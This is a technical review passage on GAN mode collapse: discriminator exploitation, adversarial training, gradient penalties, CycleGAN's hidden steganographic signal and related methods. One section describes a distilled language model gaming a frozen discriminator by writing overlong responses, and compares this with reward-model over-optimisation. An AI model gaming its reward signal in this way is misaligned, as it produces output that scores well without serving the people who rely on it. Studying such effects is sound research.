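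Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. They start from an output $G(z)$ that the discriminator scores as generated. Another output $G(\hat{z})$ counts as an adversarial example of it if the discriminator scores $G(\hat{z})$ as real and

$$\|G(\hat{z}) - G(z)\|_p \leq \delta.$$

They set $\delta = 0.1$ and measured the share of a generator's outputs on CIFAR-10 that have such a partner. They plot this share for several GANs, averaged over three runs, and describe it as "sufficiently large and unstable".

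How similar the two images are depends on the norm, which the definition does not specify. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If $\delta$ limits the largest change to any single value, each value can change by up to 25 of its 255 steps, which can be easy to see. If $\delta$ limits the Euclidean length of the change, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can typically change by only about 0.0018 each, or less than half a step. A large share of partners would be much more striking under the Euclidean limit than under the per-value limit.

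Any GAN whose discriminator accepts some outputs and rejects others must have some close pairs. Both networks are normally continuous, so as $z$ moves gradually from a value that produces a rejected output to one that produces an accepted output, the score must cross the threshold. The outputs just before and after the crossing are nearly identical. The size of the share mainly reflects how steeply the score changes across the generator's outputs.

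Li and colleagues attribute the opposite scores to unrealistic perturbations that mislead the discriminator. But a large difference in score between two similar images does not show which one is better. Suppose 95% of a generator's outputs carry a faint checkerboard, real images never do, and the generator otherwise matches the data. The optimal discriminator scores an image at 0 with the checkerboard and at $1/(1+0.05) = 0.95$ without it. The two images are almost identical but get opposite scores, so they satisfy the definition. Yet both scores are correct, and the noise is in the image that the discriminator rejects.

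The measurement also doesn't show how often the generator produces the accepted partner. Finding one requires searching over $z$, which Li and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to do during training. A partner found by search may be very rare among random outputs, and its high score may be unrelated to the generator's recent updates.

In a separate test, they attacked a DCGAN discriminator trained on MNIST by changing pixels along its gradient in repeated steps. The attack succeeded after an average of 3.2 steps for generated digits and 3.88 for real ones, and the altered digits looked the same as the originals. Odena doubted accidental attacks partly because deliberate ones usually take tens of steps, so these results weaken that argument somewhat. But the number of steps depends on the step size, and this attack edited pixels directly instead of going through a generator's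 weights.

The two averages also provide a rough check on the expectation of Liu and colleagues that discriminators are less vulnerable around generated images than around real ones. This discriminator was about equally vulnerable around both, although the generated digits came from a generator that had not converged. When Li and colleagues trained the discriminator on attacked images of both kinds, the averages rose to 37.36 steps for generated digits and 7.44 for real ones. (Their text describes this as a reduction, but the numbers mean that the attack became harder.)

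### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

Training can make a generator hide an optimised signal in its images, at least when another network learns to use it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate images between two collections without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a second generator, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two discriminators judge whether the results look like real maps and real photographs. A further loss penalises differences between an image and its round-trip translation:

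$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and it should be impossible to recover the exact photograph from its map. The trained networks still restored details such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the roof looked plain grey in the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map, they saw faint variation in areas that had seemed empty.

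They then damaged the maps to find what kind of signal carried the photograph's details. Random noise with a standard deviation of only about 3 of the 256 brightness levels had almost the maximum effect on the reconstructed photograph. Smoother noise, which varies little between neighbouring pixels, had much less effect, so most of the information is in the map's very fine detail. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some of that detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

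The signal can carry information about several edits at once. The researchers separately painted a tree in two places on a grass field, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. The photograph reconstructed from this map contained both trees. Adding one tree's signal to an unrelated map did not always produce a tree, so the signal depends partly on the rest of the image.

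Chu and colleagues compare the hidden signal to an adversarial attack. Starting from almost any map, they could use gradient descent to find an invisible change that made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. The attack's objective has nearly the same form as the first part of the round-trip loss, but the attack adjusts the map's pixels, while CycleGAN's training adjusts the weights of $F$. The change needed for a successful attack shrank as training went on, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint signals.

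This result weakens two of Odena's reasons for doubting accidental attacks. Training updated weights instead of pixels and used many photographs, yet it produced a signal that works even for photographs outside the training set. However, $F$ and $G$ both train to reduce the round-trip loss, so $G$ learns to read the signal, whereas a discriminator that could detect the signal would learn to reject it. CycleGAN's discriminators did not prevent the signal from forming, but there is no evidence that they scored the maps higher because of it. The maps looked realistic, so this is not a case of collapse.

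### Generators trained against fixed classifiers

Other experiments make a generator's task easier by giving it a target that never changes. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, first trained a set of GANs and froze them. They then trained separate classifiers to tell the GANs' images from real ones. Finally, they trained new GANs from scratch, with a generator loss that combined each GAN's own discriminator $D$ with a frozen classifier $C$:

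$$-\log D(G(z)) - \varphi \log C(G(z))$$

The weight $\varphi$ determines how much the classifier matters. The researchers then tested the new generators on held-out classifiers trained on a different subset of the original GANs, to see whether a generator had learned to fool one network or a whole family of them.

On MNIST, they used a small DCGAN and rescaled the two loss terms so that their weights added up to 1. At high values of $\varphi$, the generator fooled the classifier in its loss but not the five held-out classifiers, and the digits deteriorated as $\varphi$ increased. This is close to the pattern expected from exploitation, because optimising against one network made it accept worsening outputs that similar networks still rejected. But that network was the frozen classifier, not the discriminator. At the largest value, $\varphi = 10^6$, the discriminator accounted for only about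 a millionth of the loss, so its continued training could hardly affect the generator.

StyleGAN2, by contrast, learned to fool the classifier early in training on the FFHQ face photographs, with no visible loss of image quality. The table gives the average share of generated faces that held-out classifiers still recognised as generated. Each column is for a generator trained against one of three standard image-classifier designs.

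| Held-out classifier | Trained against ResNet-50 | Trained against Inception-v3 | Trained against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that fooled one ResNet-50 classifier also fooled nearly all the others, so it had found more than noise specific to one set of weights. Separately trained copies of the same design apparently rely on many of the same features. Results were less consistent across copies of MobileNetV2, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the other two designs. These copies formed groups, and a generator that fooled one copy usually fooled the rest of that copy's group but could fail completely against another group. Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small classifier learns only some of the traces that distinguish generated images from real ones.

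They repeated the procedure with ResNet-50 classifiers until they had trained five rounds of GANs. Each GAN had to fool a classifier from every earlier round. New classifiers still recognised 99.6% of the second round's images and 85.8% of the fifth's, but classifiers from later rounds recognised less than 1% of the first round's images. The generators had therefore replaced one set of detectable traces with another. The average FID stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 in all five rounds, so fooling the classifiers did not measurably bring the images closer to the data. This fits the definition of exploitation, although FID could miss a small improvement. The experiment also shows that a generator can exploit a fixed network while its images remain convincing.

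In another version of the experiment, each round of GANs had to fool only the classifiers from the previous round. The GANs succeeded, but classifiers from two rounds earlier easily recognised their images. The generators appeared to alternate between two sets of traces, much as a generator cycles between modes when its discriminator forgets earlier ones.

### Frozen and updated discriminators

BigGAN collapsed immediately when its researchers froze its discriminator, so continued updating clearly matters. A more recent comparison comes from language models. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, from the teacher's text alone. The student acts as the generator, and a discriminator gives each response a score $D$. For a teacher's response $y_T$ and a student's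 response $y_S$ to the same prompt, the discriminator minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss is low when the teacher's response scores well above the student's.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through a response to the student's weights. Instead, the student generates eight responses to each prompt, and a reinforcement-learning update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The student can therefore learn to exploit a weakness in the discriminator only after happening to generate a response that does so, whereas an image generator receives a gradient that directly indicates how to raise the score.

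In the frozen version of the experiment, the researchers first trained the student on the teacher's responses. They then trained the discriminator for two passes through the data while the student stayed fixed. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student to raise the score the discriminator gave it. After about 300 steps, the student began to write excessively long responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). The teacher's responses average 329 tokens on test prompts from the same source. Ye and colleagues report no such behaviour over thousands of steps when both networks kept training.

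The frozen discriminator led to degenerate outputs, but the reported problem is excessive length, not repetition or loss of meaning. The two versions also differ in how the discriminator was trained, since the frozen one had first trained for two passes against a student that never changed. When Schäfer and colleagues over-trained a discriminator on MNIST in a similar way, it became easier to beat. Some of the student's success may therefore have come from the discriminator's training before it was frozen.

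Responses also grew longer with the updated discriminator, though much less. The largest student's average response on the main test set rose from 322 to 439 tokens, about a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to use partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length. The extra length could be a mild form of the same exploitation or a harmless difference in style. Human judges generally preferred the trained students to the original models.

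A frozen discriminator can mislead a student even if it was perfect when its training stopped. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

Here $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of giving that response, $q$ is the corresponding probability for the student that the discriminator trained against, and $c$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. If the two models' responses differ only in length, with averages of 329 tokens for the teacher and 319 for the student, and both lengths follow normal distributions with the same spread, the ideal score rises linearly with length. A response of 1,300 tokens would be extremely rare from either model, but it is more likely to have come from the teacher, so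 it scores higher than a typical teacher response. If the discriminator keeps training, the slope reverses once the student's average length exceeds the teacher's. This is only a possible explanation of the long responses, but it requires no error in the discriminator's original judgement.

Ma and colleagues argue that even a continually updated discriminator may forget earlier failures if it trains only on the latest responses. For example, if a student's usual mistake changes from false statements to unhelpful refusals, the discriminator stops training on false statements, even though the student could start making them again. They therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. With this change, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once rather than six times in one run of 748 updates. Three language models used as judges also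 rated the resulting students 1 to 2 percentage points higher on average.

When accuracy falls below chance, the discriminator scores the student's response above the teacher's more than half the time. This could happen when the student exploits the discriminator, but only reading the responses would show whether they were bad. Ma and colleagues also caution that each student produces its own responses, so the comparison does not isolate the change in the discriminator.

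*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that joint training is stable, saying it suffers from "severe training instability", but the paper promotes a rival method that uses no discriminator. Instability is also a different problem from exploitation, since training can swing back and forth without the student finding bad responses that score well.

### Which experiments come closest to collapsed outputs

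The table ranks the experiments by how directly they bear on collapsed outputs, with the most direct first.

| Experiment | Outputs | Network that accepted them | Still training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN with a frozen discriminator | Collapsed images | Its own discriminator | No |
| Pathak and Dufour, DCGAN with a high classifier weight | Degraded digits | The classifier in the loss | No |
| Ye and colleagues, frozen discriminator | Overlong text | The frozen discriminator | No |
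| Li and colleagues, pairs of outputs | Ordinary generated images | The GAN's own discriminator | Yes |
| Pathak and Dufour, StyleGAN2 | Faces of unchanged quality | The classifier in the loss | No |
| Chu and colleagues, CycleGAN | Realistic maps with a hidden signal | The second generator, which used the signal | Yes, towards a shared goal |
| Liu and colleagues, pixel attack | Real images altered by the researchers | None, since the attack caused rejection | No |

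Under the exploitation hypothesis, an ordinary GAN's discriminator accepts collapsed outputs while it is still training. None of these experiments shows this. In the BigGAN experiment, the discriminator accepted collapsed outputs but was no longer being trained. Researchers could test the hypothesis by recording the discriminator's scores for individual real and generated images throughout an ordinary collapse.

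### Whether mode collapse is over-optimisation

Language model developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to raise the predicted rating. At first the actual ratings improve too, but with enough optimisation they fall while the predicted ratings keep rising. This is over-optimisation of a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Researchers disagree about whether mode collapse in GANs is another example.

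The argument that repetitive and meaningless GAN outputs exploit discriminator weaknesses is that a learned score can match the real goal closely on ordinary inputs but reach its maximum on very different ones. Searching for the maximum leads towards unusual inputs, where the score and the goal are most likely to disagree. A GAN is similar because the discriminator learns to judge the generator's outputs while the generator learns to satisfy the discriminator. The two networks could therefore settle on outputs that no person would consider good.

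The main objection is that a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest outputs, whereas the reward model in the standard reward-model experiments trains only on responses from the original language model. Training on the latest outputs should reduce over-optimisation, so the fact that GANs still collapse suggests a different cause.

Another objection is that small batches cause mode dropping. If the data contain 1,000 equally common kinds of image, a random batch of 64 includes about 62 of them on average, while a batch of 2,048, the size BigGAN used, includes about 871. Larger batches might then fix mode dropping without removing any weakness in the discriminator. They improved BigGAN's images, but its training still ended in collapse.

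Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the proxy. When a generator drops B because A scores slightly higher, both scores can be correct, and the proxy that fails is the average of the separate scores. Mode dropping is over-optimisation in this broad sense, but more accurate scores would not necessarily prevent it. The language-model example is over-optimisation in a narrower sense: the score is wrong for the outputs that optimisation produces. The images that BigGAN generated against its frozen discriminator also fit this sense.

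Cycling falls between the two, because the discriminator scores the generator's previous outputs correctly but its new ones wrongly. Unrolling lets the generator's update account for the discriminator's response. It reduced mode dropping on small problems, so optimising too far against outdated scores probably contributes to mode dropping. BigGAN's ordinary collapse is harder to classify, because changing the relative training speed of the two networks gave mixed results.

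## What happens when the discriminator is made robust

If generators produce repetitive or meaningless images because they exploit the discriminator, a discriminator that is harder to exploit should reduce the problem. Researchers have tried to build one by limiting how sharply its score can change as the image changes, and by training it on images altered to fool it. Both approaches usually improve the generated images, but reduced exploitation may explain little of the improvement.

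### Limits on the slope of the score

The Lipschitz constant of a discriminator is the largest possible ratio between a change in its raw score and the change in the image that causes it:

$$\|D\|_L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|D(x) - D(y)|}{\|x - y\|}$$

If the discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of 1, moving an image by a Euclidean distance of 0.2 changes its score by at most 0.2. This constraint entered GAN research through the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose discriminator maximises the gap between the average raw scores of real and generated images. Li and colleagues explain that the theory behind that loss requires a discriminator with a constant of 1. The table lists common ways to limit the discriminator's slope.

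| Method | What it limits | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | The size of each weight | Everywhere |
| Spectral normalisation | How much each layer can stretch a difference between inputs | Everywhere |
| WGAN-GP | The length of the gradient, which it pushes towards 1 | Random points between real and generated images |
| R1 penalty | The length of the gradient, which it pushes towards 0 | Real images |
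| R2 penalty | The length of the gradient, which it pushes towards 0 | Generated images |

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Neither the layers nor the ReLU functions between them can then enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1.

Gradient penalties act only at the points sampled during training, so the discriminator's score can remain steep elsewhere. Liu and Hsieh observed a similar gap in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial images. The gradient of its loss settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on test images. A discriminator could likewise be smooth around its training images and steep around the generator's next outputs.

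Scaling down a discriminator does not make it robust. The linear discriminator with 3,072 weights of $\pm 0.5$ has a Lipschitz constant of about 27.7. Dividing its weights by 27.7 brings the constant down to 1, but it shrinks the generated image's logit from $-4$ to $-0.14$. The aligned change of $1/255$ per value now adds only 0.22, but that still gets the image accepted. Limiting the slope helps because it changes what the discriminator learns. The discriminator can then lower its loss most by responding to large differences between real and generated images, and invisible differences become less useful for lowering it.

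Some causes of collapse should remain under any such limit. In the A and B example, a tiny difference in score is enough for the generator to drop B. Photographs of different things are far apart in pixel values, so even a very smooth discriminator can score one higher than another. The limit also allows the score to change more over greater distances, so it does not rule out fooling inputs far from the data. Robustness should mainly reduce what the generator can gain from small, meaningless changes.

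Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, prove a result of this kind. Let $\ell(G)$ be the value of the game once the discriminator has given its best reply to generator $G$, and let $u$ be a small perturbation of the outputs. If such perturbations change the discriminator's loss by less than $\epsilon$ on average, then

$$|\ell(G) - \ell(G+u)| < \epsilon.$$

The discriminator that is best against $G$ does almost as well against $G+u$, so the perturbed generator has little advantage after the discriminator is retrained. The same argument works with the two generators swapped. The discriminator only has to be robust on average over the generator's outputs, which is easier to achieve than robustness everywhere. But the bound covers one small change, and many small changes can still add up to a large gain.

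### Training the discriminator on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes the discriminator to attacks while it learns. In the version by Liu and colleagues, each iteration has these steps:

1. Update the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images as usual.
2. Use the gradient from that update to change each pixel value of the real images by $1/255$, in whichever direction makes them look less real to the discriminator.
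3. Update the discriminator again, with the altered images labelled as real.
4. Update the generator as usual, with unaltered images.

Other methods differ mainly in which images they attack and how:

- In Rob-GAN, Liu and Hsieh attack every batch of real images in several steps before passing it to the discriminator, and leave generated images unaltered.
- Li and colleagues attack both kinds of image in one step. The attack moves a real image's score towards the average for generated images, and a generated image's score towards the average for real ones. These targets move as the discriminator learns.
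- Zhou and Krähenbühl attack only generated images. They keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty on the squared change in score that the attack causes. In a stronger variant, robust feature matching, the penalty applies to changes in the discriminator's last layer of features.

All of these methods usually lower FID, but by very different amounts.

| Source and model | Dataset | FID without attacks | FID with attacks |
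|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DCGAN, real images attacked | CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 26.54 |
| Liu and colleagues, DCGAN, both kinds attacked | CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 26.24 |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet | LSUN bedrooms | 175.70 | 45.96 |
| Li and colleagues, SNGAN | CIFAR-10 | 19.75 | 17.93 |
| Li and colleagues, InfoMaxGAN | CIFAR-10 | 17.71 | 17.69 |
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, standard GAN loss | CIFAR-10 | 34.25 | 24.06 |

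SNGAN is a GAN with spectral normalisation, and InfoMaxGAN adds an objective that encourages informative features. InfoMaxGAN barely improved on CIFAR-10, but it improved from 41.81 to 38.83 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The benefit therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

Results differ on which images to attack. In the DCGAN experiment, attacking real images produced most of the gain. With SNGAN, attacking only real images gave an FID of 19.48 and attacking only generated images gave 19.64, both close to the 19.75 without attacks. Attacking both was the only option that made a clear difference. The SNGAN results fit poorly with Liu and colleagues' view that the discriminator needs little extra protection around generated images. The two groups used different networks and attacks, so neither result is conclusive.

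The advantage over ordinary gradient penalties is also uncertain. Zhou and Krähenbühl report an FID of 24.06 on CIFAR-10 for their adversarial method and 30.22 for a gradient penalty with the same GAN loss. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using the published code and found the reverse order, with 29.37 for the adversarial method and 27.80 for the gradient penalty. They were promoting a third method, which scored 26.98.

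Robust feature matching has broader support. Zhou and Krähenbühl drew 55 random combinations of loss, network and training settings, and trained each combination four ways. Robust feature matching gave the best FID in 37 cases, a gradient penalty in 11, random noise in 6 and no regularisation in 1.

### Attacking the generator's own update

These methods leave the generator's update unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried attacking the generated images during that update, so that the generator learned from the discriminator's response to altered versions of its outputs. SNGAN's FID rose to 309, and its Inception score fell from 7.84 to 1.59, close to the minimum of 1. Making the discriminator robust at the same time hardly helped, since attacking the images in both networks' updates still gave an FID of 292.

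They conclude that the attack breaks the generator's gradient, but do not investigate how. One possibility is that the attack alters a bad output to raise its score before the discriminator judges it, so the generator receives feedback about an image it did not produce.

The attack could also reward the generator for seeking out weak points. Suppose the discriminator has raw score $s$ and the attack moves a generated image $x$ by $\epsilon \nabla s(x)$. To first order, its score becomes

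$$s(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla s(x)\|^2.$$

The discriminator is trained to lower this quantity, so it becomes less steep around generated images. The generator is trained to raise it. If the generator's gradient also passes through the attack, the generator can raise the quantity by moving its outputs to where the discriminator is steepest and therefore easiest to fool. The term that protects the discriminator during its own update would then encourage the generator to exploit it. Blocking the gradient through the attack would test this explanation. If training recovered, the reward for steepness probably caused the failure.

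### Fewer adversarial outputs or smoother training

The same calculation shows why it is hard to credit the FID gains to reduced exploitation. When Li and colleagues attack a real image $x$ that scores above the average generated image, its score under the WGAN loss becomes approximately

$$s(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla s(x)\|^2.$$

The discriminator is trained to raise the scores of real images, so it learns to keep the gradient small. This is a gradient penalty on real images, weighted by the attack strength $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues expect the penalty to apply in most cases, but if the discriminator wrongly scores the real image below the average generated one, the sign reverses and the method rewards a steep gradient instead. They argue that this helps the discriminator correct its mistake.

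Liu and colleagues' method also amounts to a gradient penalty when the attack is small. A gradient penalty can stabilise training even if the generator never produces an adversarial output, because it prevents abrupt changes in the discriminator's feedback. Better images therefore do not show that exploitation was the original problem.

Some results support this simpler explanation. Adding adversarial training to WGAN-GP, which already has a gradient penalty, lowered its FID only from 37.22 to 36.62. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the overlap between adversarial training and the gradient penalty. On CelebA, Zhou and Krähenbühl lowered the FID of a standard GAN from 34.63 to 14.23 by adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs. Their adversarial penalty lowered it to 12.04, so random noise achieved most of the improvement without a search for the discriminator's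 weak directions.

Other results suggest that adversarial training does more than an ordinary penalty. It improved SNGAN even though spectral normalisation already limited its discriminator's slope. Li and colleagues also compared adversarial training with a plain penalty that pushes the gradient towards zero. With the standard GAN loss, the plain penalty reached an FID of 29.76 and adversarial training 26.98. With the WGAN loss, the gap was much wider, at 43.06 against 25.67. But the plain penalty did far worse there than no regularisation (29.43), so its weight may have been too high. WGAN-GP's penalty, which pushes the gradient towards 1, scored 26.03, almost as good as adversarial training.

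The controls of Liu and colleagues do not separate the explanations either. Updating the discriminator twice on the same unaltered images did not help, and their Gaussian noise control shows that the direction of the attack matters. But random noise raises the discriminator's score about as often as it lowers it, so its first-order effects cancel and it creates almost no gradient penalty. Replacing the attack with noise therefore also removed most of the smoothing.

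Adversarial training raised the discriminator's accuracy on attacked real images from 50% to 93%. It also reduced the share of generated images that have a nearly identical version the discriminator scores as real. These measurements don't establish that the generator had been exploiting the discriminator, because making the score less sensitive to small changes in the image would produce both results either way. A better comparison would train a second discriminator with a gradient penalty, so that the average slope of its score matches that of the adversarially trained one, and then check which generator produces repetitive or meaningless images less often.

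### Evidence about collapse

FID measures quality and variety together, so these gains alone are weak evidence about collapse. The drop from 175.70 to 45.96 on LSUN bedrooms suggests that adversarial training rescued a run that had largely failed. Liu and colleagues also show collapsed CIFAR-10 samples from a standard GAN next to varied samples from an adversarially trained one. They do not count the kinds of image each generator produces in either comparison, or report whether the discriminator accepted the failed outputs.

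Li and colleagues also trained small GANs on synthetic data, points from nine Gaussian clusters in a plane, which make missing modes easier to see. When the clusters were equally common, the ordinary GAN still fitted them poorly after 10,000 iterations, while adversarial training brought the outputs closer to the data within 2,000. When some clusters were much rarer than others, the ordinary GAN lost some of the rare ones, and adversarial training greatly reduced the problem. This is their most direct evidence about mode dropping, but it consists of plots without mode counts. They did not test whether a gradient penalty would have worked as well.

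Lin and colleagues measured the effect of a gradient penalty without adversarial training. On a mixture of several Gaussians, adding the R1 penalty raised recall from 0.184 to 0.267 and coverage from 0.083 to 0.283. They write that the penalised generator reached every cluster, which seems inconsistent with such low recall. On a grid of 25 clusters, the penalty raised coverage from 0.218 to 0.314 but lowered recall slightly, from 0.947 to 0.911. Smoothing the discriminator thus reduced collapse in both tests but did not come close to eliminating it.

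Even on images, a robust discriminator cannot compensate for a poor loss. AC-GAN, a GAN whose discriminator also predicts class labels, often ignores its noise input $z$ and returns a fixed image for each label. Liu and Hsieh trained it with adversarial attacks under both its original loss and a revised one that does not use generated images to train the discriminator's class predictions. The original loss still produced more distorted images than the revised one. Adding attacks improved training and, by their estimate, made it three to seven times faster.

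### Training without a measure of similarity

Schäfer and colleagues object that most gradient penalties rely on pixel distance, which can be large between an image and a slightly warped copy. A Lipschitz limit then lets the discriminator score the two very differently, while restricting its response to more visible differences. They also argue that nobody has a measure that matches human perception, and that GANs based on other mathematical distances have not generally outperformed WGAN-GP.

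This objection is weaker for very small attacks, because a change of $1/255$ per pixel value is hard to notice. Liu and colleagues found that attacks between $0.5/255$ and $3/255$ improved FID, but that stronger ones made it worse than using no attack, because the discriminator had to classify visibly degraded images as real. Even a small attack may do some harm, since a discriminator that ignores faint patterns cannot train the generator to remove a faint checkerboard.

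Schäfer and colleagues propose changing the updates instead of restricting the discriminator. In competitive gradient descent, each player accounts for the move that the other is about to make. If $f$ is the value that $x$ tries to lower and $y$ tries to raise, the two steps $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ solve

$$\Delta x = -\eta\,(\nabla_x f + D_{xy}f\,\Delta y), \qquad \Delta y = \eta\,(\nabla_y f + D_{yx}f\,\Delta x).$$

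The second-derivative terms, $D_{xy}f$ and $D_{yx}f$, describe how one player's move changes the other's gradient. Without them, the updates are ordinary simultaneous gradient steps.

In the game $f = xy$, ordinary simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium, whereas competitive gradient descent divides the distance to it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the players are about 39% closer to the equilibrium after 100 steps. Only the generator anticipates its opponent in unrolling, but in competitive gradient descent the discriminator also anticipates how the generator could exploit its next move.

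On CIFAR-10, Schäfer and colleagues took an existing WGAN-GP implementation, removed the gradient penalty and trained it with an adaptive version of their method. This combination achieved the highest Inception score of all those they tested, including gradient penalties and spectral normalisation with the Adam optimiser, and the FID results were consistent with this. An explicit limit on the discriminator's slope is therefore not always necessary for stable training. But the method was much slower than spectral normalisation because each step requires second derivatives. It also failed to converge with the original GAN loss when regularisation was absent or very weak.

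"Implicit competitive regularization in GANs" attributes the success of GANs to the effect in its title, the tendency of joint training to stabilise solutions that neither network would keep if it trained alone. In the paper's example, the game $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$, $y$ diverges to infinity if it trains against a fixed $x$. Joint training converges when $x$ has a learning rate of 0.09 and $y$ a rate of 0.01, but diverges when both rates are 0.03. The paper compares $y$ to a discriminator that learns slowly because the generator's remaining flaws are hard to find. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate is not equivalent, since doing so made BigGAN collapse immediately.

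### R3GAN

Gradient penalties are central to a more recent attempt at stable GANs. R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, uses a relativistic loss. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) defines this kind of loss through the difference between the raw scores $C$ of a real item $x_r$ and a generated item $x_g$. In the standard version, the discriminator minimises

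$$-\log \sigma\left(C(x_r) - C(x_g)\right).$$

*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the discriminator as estimating the probability that a real sample is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. The generator minimises the same loss with the two scores swapped. R3GAN adds gradient penalties to this loss. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses R3GAN's recipe to train a comparison model. It applies the R1 penalty to real data and the R2 penalty to generated data, and reduces the weight of both from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

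Huang and colleagues say that their loss addresses mode dropping and failure to converge, which earlier GANs handled with improvised tricks. They prove local convergence, meaning that training will reach the equilibrium if it starts close enough. A generator that collapses early may never get that close, so the proof does not rule out collapse.

The relativistic loss also rewards repeating one output when the discriminator is fixed. The generator's loss falls as $C(x_g)$ rises, whichever real image the discriminator uses for comparison, so the generator minimizes its loss by producing only the highest-scoring output. Any protection against mode dropping must come from how the two networks learn together.

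A workshop version of the paper, *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN! a Modern Baseline GAN* (2024), reports that R3GAN surpasses StyleGAN2 on several image datasets and on Stacked MNIST, the dataset of 1,000 digit combinations. R3GAN differs from StyleGAN2 in architecture as well as loss, so the comparison does not show how much the gradient penalties contributed to mode coverage.

Lin and colleagues tested the relativistic loss on two synthetic datasets and still found many-to-one collapse. They show the results only as plots. They used small networks with two hidden layers, so R3GAN's full image model may behave differently.

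### Pairing each output with its random vector

A smoother discriminator does not directly require different values of $z$ to give different outputs. Lin and colleagues add this requirement through pairing regularisation. For a batch of $B$ random vectors, a separate pairing network computes a similarity $\ell_{ij}$ between output $G(z_i)$ and vector $z_j$. The generator and the pairing network then train together to minimise

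$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(\ell_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\ell_{ij})},$$

which is low when the network can tell which vector produced each output. If all 64 outputs in a batch are identical, the network can only guess, and the loss cannot fall below $\log 64 = 4.16$. With eight groups of eight identical outputs, the limit is $\log 8 = 2.08$. Minibatch discrimination also reacts to similar outputs, but it passes that information to the discriminator, whereas the pairing loss trains the generator directly.

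On the Gaussian mixture where the R1 penalty gave a coverage of only 0.283, pairing alone reached 0.483 but still missed a cluster. Combining pairing with R1 raised coverage to 0.861 and recall to 0.957. This suggests that the penalty helps the generator reach more clusters, while pairing spreads its outputs within them. On the ring, where missing clusters are not an issue, pairing reached a coverage of 0.851 without a gradient penalty.

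The benefit of pairing on images depends on how the GAN is trained. For StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, pairing raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 and lowered FID from 9.219 to 8.597. With adaptive augmentation, coverage rose only from 0.780 to 0.784. Lin and colleagues suggest that augmentation hides many-to-one collapse without removing it. Another possible explanation is that augmentation removed most of the collapse that pairing could fix. Without augmentation, doubling the pairing weight from 0.05 to 0.10 increased coverage by only 0.005 and reduced precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, from 0.677 to 0.650.

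The generator could also lower the pairing loss by marking almost identical images with faint patterns that identify the random vector $z$. The generator and the pairing network share a goal, as CycleGAN's two generators did when they learned to use a hidden signal. The large gains on synthetic data are unlikely to come from such marks alone, because the coverage measurements do not use the pairing network. For images, one could test for hidden marks by adding faint noise or JPEG compression to the outputs and checking whether the pairing network can still match each one to its $z$.

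## Tests that separate optimised noise from random noise

A discriminator can accept a meaningless image because it happens to score some random patterns highly, or because optimisation shaped the image to get a high score. The two kinds of image can look alike. An accepted output may also be a copy of a training item, or a good new sample that only looks strange to the person inspecting it. The table shows what each of these four accounts predicts in five tests. D marks predictions supported by experiments on GAN discriminators, C marks those supported only by experiments on other networks, and R marks those based on reasoning. Many of the experiments used a related set-up instead of the exact test.

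| Test | Random noise | Optimised noise | Memorised sample | New realistic sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score compared with matched random images | Within their range (R) | Above nearly all of them (C) | Above nearly all of them (R) | Above nearly all of them (R) |
| Score under held-out discriminators | Low (D) | Often much lower than under the original discriminator (C) | High if they trained on the same item (R) | High (D) |
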